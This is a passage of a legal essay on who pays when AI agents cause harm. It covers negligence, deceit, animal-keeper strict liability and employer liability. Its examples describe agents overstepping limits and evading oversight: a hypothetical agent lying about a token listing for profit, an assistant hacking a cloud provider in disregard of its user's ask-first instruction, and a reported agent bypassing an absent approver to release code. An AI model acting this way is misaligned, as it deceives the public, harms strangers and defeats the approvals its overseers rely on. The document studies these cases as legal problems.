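One reason courts give for the rule is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. When a power cut stops a factory, the factory loses profit, then its customers do, and so on. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Spartan Steel*, Lord Denning said that power cuts are a risk everyone runs, and that it is better for many people to bear small losses than for one contractor to bear them all.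 Economists point out that one person's financial loss is often another's gain, as when the factory's customers buy their steel from a competitor.

These reasons apply only partly to the token case. The deployer could not have known how many people would buy, and much of the $2,000,000 the buyers lost went to other holders who sold at the peak price. But the buyers lost money by believing a false statement addressed to the public, not through a chain of other people's contracts.

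The rule also undermines the deterrence argument for negligence. The $2,000,000 in the calculation above belongs to strangers, so if the deployer owes them nothing, it saves no money by spending $10,000 to review the agent's posts.

Herbosch mentions that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss but does not pursue the point. He discusses deployers only where a duty of care exists. Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defense of negligence for general-purpose AI models, presents tort law mainly as a way to govern serious risks of physical injury. Their arguments therefore do not settle whether negligence law can protect people who lose only money.

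The rule is not universal. French law has no general bar of this kind. Singapore's courts apply the same test for a duty of care to every type of loss, though they still ask whether the parties were closely enough connected and whether policy weighs against a duty.

The main exception in English law comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy, relied on its careless answer and lost money. The House of Lords held that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it, but the bank was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the Taskforce's January 2026 draft treated this kind of special relationship as necessary for liability for economic loss. The draft gave two important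 settings for such a relationship: the use of AI by professionals and false statements by chatbots.

A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. That customer was dealing directly with the airline, but a statement to the public at large is much less likely to create a duty. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on a company's published accounts to buy its shares.

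### Deceit without a deceiver

Courts are more generous to victims of fraud. A person who commits deceit has to pay for pure economic loss, and in English law cannot reduce the damages by arguing that the victim was gullible. But the claimant has to prove dishonesty, not just carelessness. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), the defendant must have known the statement was false, not believed it was true, or not cared whether it was true.

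An AI agent may make a false statement without any human being dishonest, and the law does not recognize a state of mind in the agent itself. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce thinks a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the output to be false, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman adds that this person need not have read the particular message, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

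A deployer who tells an agent to spread rumors about a token is liable even if the agent chooses the words. A deployer who tells it only to "grow the wallet" probably is not. That changes if the deployer sees the agent publish a false claim and leaves it running because the claims are profitable, which looks like recklessness about the next false claim.

The model developer might know from its tests that the model sometimes lies to make money, while the deployer who publishes the posts does not. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining what a property owner knew with what his estate agent innocently said. By analogy, a court is unlikely to find fraud by combining a developer's general knowledge with a deployer's innocent publication.

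### The assistant that hacked a cloud provider

The hardest case for negligence law is one where everyone took care. IMDA's group built such a case around Alice, the imaginary consumer with a ready-made assistant. She lets it read a document, stored by a cloud provider, that contains her personal and credit card details. With each new task, she tells it to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact step.

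Alice asks the assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight the cloud provider is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot reach the document. It hacks into the provider's servers, despite their industry-standard security. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the assistant recognizes that it should consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

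The cloud provider and its customers want compensation. The table shows what the group thought reasonable care might have required of each party, and where a claim could fail.

| Party | Possible precautions | Difficulty for the claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions; guardrails against illegal acts; disclosing known weaknesses | It may have done all of this, and guardrails remain imperfect |
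| Tool provider, which supplied the browser controls | Blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly and carried out the actions that the agent selected |
| System provider | Testing for unsafe behavior; approval features; warnings | It may have no close enough relationship with the cloud provider or its customers |
| Alice | An instruction to ask first; watching the assistant work | She gave the instruction, and few people would watch an assistant at midnight |

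The group agreed that each party's carelessness could foreseeably harm others, but was less sure about proximity, the requirement that the careless party and the person harmed have a close and direct enough relationship. A duty to everyone an agent might affect would be close to a duty to the whole world. Some members answered that control can create proximity. They argued that a company that decides where and how an agent operates should have its potential victims in mind, especially if it sells the agent to the public on a large scale.

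Remoteness is another problem. The group thought a court could regard the hack as an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books classes. The supplier of such an assistant might foresee a wrong booking or an unwanted purchase, but identity theft from strangers is harder to class as the same type of harm.

However, one member described a real agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. Alice's assistant did something similar, though the consequences were different. A developer that knows of such incidents can no longer say it never expected an agent to bypass an absent approver.

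The claim could still fail for lack of proof. The assistant's reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since the assistant disregarded the one she gave, but a court could not safely take that reasoning at face value. The claimants would need technical evidence about the model's training, the product's design and Alice's prompts, and the companies they are suing hold most of it. Some members thought courts could handle this as they do other complex cases, while others thought it might be impossible to find out what went wrong.

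The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every party in the chain had taken reasonable care. In that case, the cloud provider and its customers would recover nothing under negligence law.

### California's ban on the autonomy defense

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

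The law still lets defendants raise other defenses, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was more at fault. A deployer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what the agent did. In a case like Alice's, much the same evidence could support either argument. California's position is therefore close to the Taskforce's, under which autonomy alone does not excuse a defendant but an unforeseeable act may.

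AB 316 does not create a duty of care or lift the bar on recovering purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed these businesses no duty to prevent purely financial losses. Buyers of a token would have to explain why their claim is different, and AB 316's ban on the autonomy defense would not help them do so.

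### Where jurors put the AI's share of the fault

In the United States, a jury often decides how to divide fault among the parties. Jurors may want to blame the AI system, which can't pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 American adults recruited online.

Each participant judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In the first phase, they divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

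In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system at least in part. In 27% to 73% of those responses, depending on how the researchers calculated it, the blame moved to the victim or the user in the second phase. If jurors simply treated the deployer as answerable for its system, all of that blame would have moved to the deployer.

The effect on compensation can be large. Suppose a juror in the token case puts 40% of the fault on the agent, 50% on the deployer and 10% on the buyers. If the deployer takes the agent's 40%, the buyers' award is $1,800,000. If the deployer and the buyers each take half of it, the award falls to $1,400,000. If the buyers take all of it, they are 50% at fault, and in some states a victim with half the fault gets nothing.

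In a third phase, the researchers explained rules of this kind to participants and showed them on a live calculator what each division of fault would mean in dollars. Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. Those who did gave reasons that did not mention the rule or the money.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that the victim can collect the whole award from any one of them. This would help if a court shifted blame to a user with no money, but not much if it shifted blame to the victim, because the court first deducts the victim's share from the award.

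The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that jurors will treat an agent purely as its deployer's tool. However, the range from 27% to 73% is wide, and the participants read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. Some shifts toward the victim may also be reasonable, because a juror who already thought the victim partly responsible might reasonably spread the AI's share across all the remaining parties.

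### The token case under negligence

The buyers would probably lose a negligence claim against the deployer in England and in most US states. They suffered pure economic loss, they had no prior relationship with the deployer, and a public announcement by its agent does not amount to taking on responsibility toward everyone who might read it. They would have a better chance in Singapore, but would still have to show that the relationship was close enough to create a duty of care.

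If a court did recognize a duty, the other elements would be easier to prove. On the figures used earlier, a deployer who could have required approval for public posts but chose not to was probably careless. Loss to people who trade on a false announcement is a foreseeable type of harm. Each buyer would have to show that they bought because of the announcement, which would be harder for those who only saw the price rising. The court might reduce the damages because buyers could have checked the exchange's own website. A 25% reduction would cut the award to $1,500,000, but the buyers could still collect no more than $400,000.

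The claim against the model developer is weaker because the developer supplied a general-purpose model and had no contact with the buyers. If its tests had shown that the model makes false claims when pursuing money, the harm was foreseeable, and failing to warn deployers might be careless. If it did warn them, responsibility would shift toward the deployer. Either way, the buyers would face the bar on recovering pure economic loss. The funder did not build, configure or run the agent, so finding a duty that it breached is harder still.

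The buyers would have a full claim against the deployer for deceit, but only if they could prove that the deployer knew of the lie or did not care whether the agent told the truth. The facts of the token case show neither.

Even if a court ignored the rule on economic loss, the buyers would not always recover their losses. The deployer might have tested the agent thoroughly, found no sign of dishonesty, and bought a product with no approval feature because nothing safer was available. It would then have acted reasonably, and the buyers would bear the loss even though they had no say in whether the agent ran.

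## The deployer should answer like the keeper of an animal

An animal can injure someone without anyone telling it to. It owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so its victims are in much the same position as people who lose money through an AI agent. The law has long made the animal's keeper, usually its owner or whoever has possession of it, pay for the harm, in many cases even if the keeper was careful. A similar rule for deployers would help victims when everyone took reasonable care, because negligence law gives them nothing in that case.

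Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a blog post that defends the comparison, traces it to a 2009 paper by Schaerer and colleagues. They argued that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for negligent supervision, like the owner of a domesticated animal. Liability under their proposal therefore depended on fault. In *Liability in robotics* (2010), Kelley and colleagues separated dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested banning or restricting the dangerous ones, as with dangerous dogs.

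In *Sit, Stay, Drive*, Duffy and Hopkins (2013) proposed that the owner of a self-driving car should be strictly liable for its accidents, regardless of fault, because the car, like a dog, is property that can act independently. The law firm William Mattar quotes them as concluding from dog law that strict liability is "an effective method of assessing liability for autonomous creatures".

The usual argument for making careful keepers pay is that they chose to create the risk. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, adds that strict liability seems fair when keepers can control a risk much better than potential victims, for example because the public knows little about an exotic animal. It also gives an economic reason for strict liability when the amount of harm depends heavily on how many animals people keep.

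Suppose each trading agent earns its deployer $3,000 a year and costs strangers an average of $5,000 a year, even when the deployer takes every reasonable precaution. If deployers are liable only for negligence, a careful one pays none of the $5,000 and profits from every extra agent, although each agent causes a net loss of $2,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would lose $2,000 a year on each agent and would stop running them.

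One argument against strict liability is that people accept some risks as part of ordinary life, and agents may become one of them. IMDA's group also worried that strict liability for agents could lack clear limits and create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will bear the loss.

### The rules for wild and domestic animals

The *Animals Act 1971*, which applies in England and Wales, makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its fully grown animals are normally likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls gave the example of a tiger, whose keeper is liable despite taking every precaution, and even without realizing that it is dangerous.

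For all other animals, section 2(2) of the Act requires the claimant to prove three things:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
2. That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
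3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

The main issue in *Mirvahedy* was the second requirement. One night in 1996, three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley panicked, pushed over two fences and ran about a mile to a busy road in Devon. One of them ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car, seriously injuring him. Nobody found out what had scared them. The trial judge rejected the claim that the Henleys' fencing was careless, but the House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two according to Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*. The majority held that the requirement was met because bolting is normal for a badly frightened horse, even though horses do not bolt in ordinary conditions.

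In *Mirvahedy v Henley and another*, Lord Nicholls contrasted this with a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. He thought the second requirement might not cover the cow, because all cows are heavy at all times.

A keeper has a defense if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. If the victim was only partly at fault, the court can reduce the damages.

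American law is less generous to people injured by domestic animals. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, makes the keeper of a wild animal strictly liable. According to Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the injury must result from a dangerous tendency that is typical of such animals or that the keeper has reason to know about. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if they know or have reason to know that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its class, according to vLex's *Section 16.17 Wild Animals or Abnormally Dangerous Domestic Animals* (2016).

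Bolting is normal behavior for a frightened horse, so Mirvahedy would probably have lost under the Restatement. In *Byram v. Main* (1987), Maine's highest court refused to impose strict liability for a domestic animal that strayed onto a public highway. Many states have separate statutes that make dog owners liable even for a first bite.

Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes a keeper liable if an animal kills or injures a person or damages a thing. The victim need not prove fault. But the keeper of a domestic animal that serves their profession, business or livelihood can avoid liability by proving that they supervised it with reasonable care, or that the damage would have occurred even with such care. This defense is available for a shepherd's sheepdog but not for a pet.

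If a legislature copied the German rule for AI agents, a hobbyist who ran an agent would be strictly liable, while a trading firm could avoid liability by proving reasonable care. That would be odd, since firms generally run more agents with more money. The rule would still help the firm's victims, because the firm would have to prove its care from its own records.

### A dangerous species or a dog with a record

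Courts are unlikely to hold that software is an animal, so a legislature would have to write a keeper's rule for agents. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests a new law modeled on the Animals Act, with the user as keeper. Krook uses "user" to mean the person who gives the agent its instructions, usually the deployer in commercial settings. A "dangerous species" could include agents with known criminal features, agents without safeguards, and agents built on an open-source model that nobody had tested to a proper standard.

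Krook would make users liable for harm after they lose control of an agent they knew to be dangerous. Krook acknowledges that a user would not be liable if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. This limit comes from combining the Act's two rules. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable even for its first attack, whatever the keeper knew. Knowledge matters only for other animals, so a legislature could class some agents as dangerous and drop the knowledge requirement for them.

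It would be hard to class all agents as dangerous because people already use them widely. IMDA lists coding assistants, customer service agents and calendar schedulers among those that businesses use. The danger also depends less on the model than on what the deployer connects to it. Every adult tiger is dangerous, but a model that is harmless with access to a calendar can be dangerous with $300,000 and a public account.

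A legislature could therefore classify agents by their permissions. Strict liability might apply to any agent that can spend more than $50,000 or publish to a large audience without a person's approval. A deployer could avoid strict liability by lowering the limit or adding an approval step. The rule would need to count related agents together, or a deployer could divide $300,000 among ten agents with $30,000 each.

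Treating other agents like domestic animals would give uneven results. All language models sometimes produce false statements, whatever the task. A court could compare this to the weight of a cow, a risk that is always present, and find that the second requirement of section 2(2) was not met. A model that lies mainly when it has a financial goal is more like the horse that bolts when frightened, so its keeper could be liable. People harmed by the more common flaw would then have the weaker claim, which is hard to justify when companies can redesign the software.

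### Whether one incident counts against every copy

A dog's record concerns only that dog, but thousands of agents may run on the same AI model at once. If one of them invents a stock exchange announcement, it is unclear whether the other deployers know of a dangerous characteristic in their own agents.

English law offers some support for counting the incident against all of them. New Law Journal reports that in *Welsh v Stokes* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that a claimant could prove a keeper's knowledge of a horse by showing the keeper knew how horses normally behave in the relevant circumstances. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press notes that courts seem to treat dog breeds as sub-species, which suggests that a law on agents could treat each model version as its own variety. Copies of a model are also much more alike than dogs of one breed.

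But copies can behave differently because deployers give them different instructions, memories and tools. Weightmans' *Court of Appeal provides useful guidance given for horse owners* describes *Ford v Seymour-Williams* (2021), a case about a horse that reared because of a sudden heart or circulatory problem. The claim failed because the keeper did not know that such a problem could make a horse rear. By the same reasoning, a report that a model bluffed in a simulated negotiation might not give a deployer knowledge that it would lie to the public about a token, but a report that it had invented news to raise the price of an asset probably would.

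The Animals Act refers to what the keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, actually knew. Under that test, a deployer who never reads incident reports could be safer from liability than one who studies them. The Restatement avoids this problem because having reason to know is enough. A developer's published warning could therefore put every deployer of the model on notice.

### Who the keeper is

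Under the Animals Act, anyone who owns or possesses an animal is its keeper. The head of a household is also a keeper of any animal that belongs to a member under 16. An animal can therefore have several keepers, and a victim can sue any of them. The Oxford chapter adds that one keeper may be liable to another.

This definition suits software badly. A business that subscribes to an agent on a provider's servers usually owns neither the software nor the machine it runs on. Read literally, the definition would make the provider the keeper and leave out the business that gave the agent its goal and money. If a deployer instead downloaded an open model and ran it at home, the deployer would be the keeper.

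Control is a better test, but many parties have some. The provider can suspend the account, the deployer can change the goal, and the company that rents out the server can switch the server off. A rule that covered everyone who can stop the agent would include companies that don't know what it is doing. The law could instead define the keeper as the person who runs the agent for their own purposes and can set its goals or permissions. This would usually be the deployer. A provider would also be a keeper if it operated the agent for its own benefit, for example by taking a share of its trading profits.

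A provider that only sells a monitoring service could be liable in the same way as someone who supervises an animal under German law. Under section 834 of the Civil Code (LawEuro's English version), a person who agrees by contract to supervise an animal for its keeper is also liable for the damage the animal causes, unless they prove they took reasonable care. The deployer would remain strictly liable.

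The funder is not a keeper under either test, ownership or possession. Paying for a dog's food does not give someone ownership or possession of the dog.

### Agents released "to be free"

Suppose a deployer announces that its agent should be free, moves it to a rented server that the agent pays for from its own wallet, and destroys the only password. A month later the agent defrauds someone. The deployer will say that it no longer owned or controlled the agent and could not have stopped it.

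Under section 6(3) of the Animals Act, if an animal stops being in anyone's ownership or possession, its last keeper remains its keeper until another person becomes one. A person who abandons a tiger in the countryside is therefore still liable for what it does. Under a similar provision for agents, the deployer would still be liable for the fraud a month later, even if it had abandoned the agent.

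Some legal systems are less strict. legalblog.ie's *Liability for Animals* says that in Ireland the keeper's liability after an escape presumably lasts until the animal has returned to its wild state. In Germany, according to Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany*, people who release animals into the wild are liable until the animals are "truly free-living". This rule suits beavers, which have a natural place in the landscape. If the law applied it to software, deployers would benefit from making the release as complete as possible, because an agent that earned its own money and that nobody could stop would look the most free-living.

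Under section 6(4) of the Act, someone who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or return it to its owner does not become its keeper by doing so. An agent law would need the same protection for a hosting company that freezes a runaway agent, or a security researcher who takes over its account. Without that protection, the risk of liability would give them a reason not to intervene.

Three problems would remain. First, a deployer could end its liability by transferring the agent to a new keeper, perhaps a company with no assets. A legislature could prevent this by holding the previous keeper liable unless the new one could pay.

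Second, an agent might copy itself or create other agents. Under section 6(3), an animal born in the wild has no keeper if nobody has ever owned or possessed it. Under a similar rule for agents, a copy made after the original's release could also have no keeper. An agent law should say that the keeper of an agent is also responsible for any agents it creates.

Third, somebody has to find the last keeper. Krook warns that an anonymous user may leave no trail, and compares abandoned agents to space junk, an image borrowed from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. Krook discusses one answer, which is to link each agent's actions to an identified person. Without some such record, section 6(3) would make someone liable, but nobody could identify that person.

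### An animal has no manufacturer

The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison with animals, although they agree that someone should be liable for what robots do. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, they argue that people create robots entirely, write their instructions and fully understand their circuits, whereas animals exist naturally and their owners only train them. They would base liability on robots being manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable.

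Part of this argument does not hold for AI agents, because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand and even its developer cannot fully explain a given answer. The blog post makes a similar point about opaque software, and adds that domestic animals are partly artificial too, because people have bred them for many generations.

But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the comparison leaves out the maker. Animal law places liability mainly on keepers because nobody designed the dog, whereas an AI model has a developer. If a model lies to make money, thousands of deployers may each pay for a flaw that only the developer can fix. A keeper's rule would give the developer a reason to fix it only if deployers switched to safer models or passed their costs on to the developer by contract.

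The two cases also differ in how much control the law can reasonably expect. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, through electrodes in its brain. The blog post suggests that the law does not require farmers to do the same mainly because it would be cruel. A stop button on an AI agent raises no similar objection unless the agent itself deserves moral consideration, so the law could demand more control from deployers than from farmers.

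### The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*

*Rylands v Fletcher*, the case of the burst reservoir, might offer strict liability without a new statute. Its rule covers the escape of a dangerous thing that a landowner brought onto the land for a non-natural use, and courts have applied it to activities such as hot works, which include welding. IMDA's group split over whether the rule could apply to agents. Some members thought an escape was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behavior, while others hesitated to call agentic AI a dangerous thing.

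English law poses a further obstacle because it requires an escape. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an explosion injured an inspector inside a munitions factory. The House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing dangerous had left the premises. An agent that runs on a rented server and posts a false announcement has not escaped from anyone's land. A court could reinterpret escape as loss of control, but the deployer in the token case could have stopped the agent at any time.

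The American descendant of the rule covers abnormally dangerous activities. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, the Restatement limits it to physical harm from activities that create a highly significant risk of such harm. An agent that only trades tokens poses no such risk.

### The auctioneers and the escaped virus

The animal rules have the same limit. Section 833 covers death, injury and damage to things, and the Restatement covers physical harm. The Animals Act defines "damage" to include death and personal injury but does not mention purely financial loss, which English courts are reluctant to compensate even when the defendant was careless.

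Courts have been no more generous when liability is strict. In late 1959 or early 1960, a foot-and-mouth virus allegedly escaped from a laboratory at Pirbright in Surrey and infected cattle, according to Insurance Times' *Many businesses directly affected cannot claim compensation*. The authorities canceled the livestock markets in nearby Guildford and Farnham. Auctioneers who lost business sued the laboratory in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute*, but their claims failed both in negligence and under the strict liability rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*.

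The judge, Widgery J, was concerned about how many other people could bring the same claim. As quoted in *Weller*, he pointed out that an outbreak also harms transport contractors, dairymen, sellers of cattle feed and farmers who cannot move their cattle. Lloyd's Law Reports' *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965) summarizes the outcome under *Rylands* as limiting liability to the "proximate and direct consequences" of the wrongful act.

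In 2007 the virus escaped from the Pirbright site again. The farmers whose animals were slaughtered settled. Others, whose animals were never infected, sued over losses from the government's ban on moving livestock. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) reports that the judge dismissed their claims. He accepted that some losses might count as physical damage, such as animals growing too fat while waiting for sale, but held that even these were too indirect. He also held that the bar on purely financial losses applies equally under *Rylands*, because claimants should not be able to avoid a limit on negligence by renaming their claim.

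A keeper's rule for AI agents would therefore do little for most people who lose money because of them, unless the legislature expressly included financial loss. *Weller* is a reason to draft that provision narrowly. A statute could cover people who dealt with an agent or relied on its statements, as the token buyers did, and exclude those who, like the auctioneers, lost money only because somebody else was harmed. A shopkeeper whose customer lost his savings on the token would then have no claim.

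### The token case under a keeper's rule

If a legislature copied the existing animal rules without changing the kinds of damage they cover, the buyers would probably recover nothing. The table shows what might happen if the legislature copied each rule but extended it to cover financial loss.

| Rule | What would decide the claim | Result for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals Act, dangerous species | Whether the law classes an agent with these permissions as dangerous | Liable if it does, however careful |
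| Animals Act, other animals | Whether the deployer knew that the model tends to lie in pursuit of money | Liable only with that knowledge |
| Restatement, domestic animals | Whether the tendency is abnormal for such agents, and whether the deployer had reason to know of it | Liable if public reports had singled out this model |
| German Civil Code, working animals | Whether the deployer can prove reasonable care | Liable if it could have required approval for posts but did not |

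Under the two rules that require knowledge, the claim could depend on whether the developer disclosed its test results. If the developer found that the model lies for money and warned its customers, the deployer probably knew. If the developer kept the results secret, the deployer may have had no way to know, and the developer would also escape liability because it was not a keeper. Only the dangerous-species rule avoids this gap, because it does not require knowledge.

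The deployer might argue that the buyers accepted the risk. People who buy little-known tokens know that the price may collapse, but they do not accept the risk of false news about an exchange listing. A court could still reduce the damages if the buyers failed to check the news, as it could in a negligence case. The buyers could collect no more than $400,000.

A keeper's rule is hard to extend to financial loss because one trader's gain in a market is often another's loss. This problem rarely arises with animals, since a bite is always a harm. If the agent had made no announcement and had simply sold its tokens before the price fell, the buyers would still have lost money. A rule that covered any loss an agent causes would make the deployer pay for that honest trade. The law would have to separate wrongful conduct, such as lying or theft, from ordinary competition, even though an agent cannot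 legally commit a wrong.

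## The deployer should answer like an employer

An employer is liable when its workers do wrong, but not when they merely compete. A customer has a claim if a shop assistant lies to make a sale, but the store next door has none if the assistant wins its customers away. A rule modeled on employment would distinguish an agent that defrauds people from one that trades well, which the animal rules cannot do. It would also fit how businesses use agents, many of which now do work that employees used to do.

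### How an employer becomes liable

Vicarious liability has three requirements. The defendant must have the right kind of relationship with the worker, usually employment. The worker must have committed a wrong, such as negligence or deceit. The wrong must be closely enough connected to the job. For example, a delivery company is not vicariously liable if its driver takes a private trip and hits a cyclist.

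The rule covers dishonesty as well as carelessness. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a law firm's clerk tricked a client into signing papers that transferred her property to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable, even though it didn't know about the fraud or gain from it.

A business that hires an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work, is generally not vicariously liable for the contractor's wrongs. A taxi passenger, for example, does not pay if the driver hits another car.

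Lior (2020) points out in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that making employers pay for their workers' wrongs gives them a reason to choose, train and monitor those workers carefully. Another reason for making employers pay is that they keep the profit from the work, so it is fair that they also bear the losses. The last is that an employer can usually afford the damages, or insure against them, when the worker cannot.

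A deployer sets the agent's goal and permissions and keeps what the agent earns, so its control and benefit are both reasons to hold it liable. Ability to pay is a less reliable reason, since the deployer in the token case has only $100,000.

### No employee and no wrong

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for the acts of an AI system. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person that is itself liable for the harm. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable itself.

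An employer is still liable if a human employee does wrong while using AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* says the analysis is the same as for any other wrong by staff. If a broker's employee carelessly sends clients an AI-written forecast without checking it, the broker may have to pay. If an AI agent sends the same forecast and no employee has been careless, the broker is not vicariously liable.

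American courts have described the doctrine in similar terms. In *Convit v. Wilson* (2009), one of the cases Lior cites, the District of Columbia's highest court repeated that "the master's liability is limited to that of the servant". Under that formula, if the servant is software with no liability, the master has no liability either.

Employers have sometimes had to pay even though the victim could not sue the worker. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a man carelessly injured his wife while both worked for the same employer. English law did not then let spouses sue each other, but the Court of Appeal still held the employer liable. The case gives only limited support for applying the employer's rule to AI agents, because the husband breached a duty of care to his wife, and an AI agent owes no duties.

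A legislature could respond to the Taskforce by making agents legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and personhood would not give it any more money.

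Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question. When an object does harm, the law normally traces responsibility to a person through rules such as those on animals and defective products. They expect that treating AI systems as objects will produce increasingly convoluted rulings as the systems become more autonomous.

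The Taskforce is probably right about current English law, but its position rewards companies for replacing people with agents. Suppose a company employs someone to promote tokens, and each year there is a 1% chance that the promoter will lie and cost buyers $2,000,000. The company would pay an average of $20,000 a year. If it switches to an agent that is twice as likely to lie, the expected harm rises to $40,000 a year, but the company's vicarious liability falls to zero.

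### Substitutes for the employee

Lior argues that an AI agent is an instrument that can never pay for the harm it does, so liability falls only on its principal, the person for whom it acts. Lior calls this the *respondeat superior* analogy, after the Latin name for an employer's liability ("let the master answer").

Lior identifies the principal as whoever is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent. In 2020, Lior expected this to be the developer more often at first, and the operator or owner more often as agents became common. Courts would decide case by case, because fixing the principal in advance would ignore who had control. The drawback is that deployers and their insurers could not be sure beforehand who would have to pay.

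*Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes a more definite test. A corporation employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for what the algorithm does as if a human employee had done it. Diamantis wrote the test for corporations, but an individual who runs a trading agent for profit has the same control and benefit.

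### Substitutes for the wrong

If a deployer is liable as though a human had acted, a court must still decide whether the human would have committed a wrong. Lior says little about this step and describes the outcome as strict liability for the damage an agent causes. In trading, strict liability would have the same problem as the keeper's rule, because the deployer would owe money to people whom its agent had honestly outperformed.

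In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Because AI agents lack human intentions, Ayres and Balkin propose two approaches. The law could ascribe intentions to the software, by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could set an objective standard of conduct for the people who design, maintain and use it.

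The law often requires proof of a guilty mind because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may keep quiet. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They are right about the software, but the deployer is a person or company that would have to pay the damages, and may well publish less as a result. A rule that attributed an intention to deceive too readily could discourage useful automated reporting as well as fraud.

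Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns conduct and intent to someone. Courts already infer people's intentions from their actions, and they attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. By the paper's account, courts could likewise treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold a person or company, rather than the agent, liable.

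Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, set out the five factors that Gervais and Nay would consider:

- how far the agent went beyond what a human directed;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain or reconstruct;
- where it was operating, including whether it dealt with vulnerable people.

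The first factor reduces what a deployer gains by staying ignorant. Vague instructions leave a larger gap between what the deployer directed and what the agent did, so the agent's conduct is more likely to count as intentional. But the factors are better evidence about the system than about any particular statement. An opaque, persistent agent can still make an honest mistake, so a court would also need evidence about the statement itself.

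### An agent that breaks its instructions

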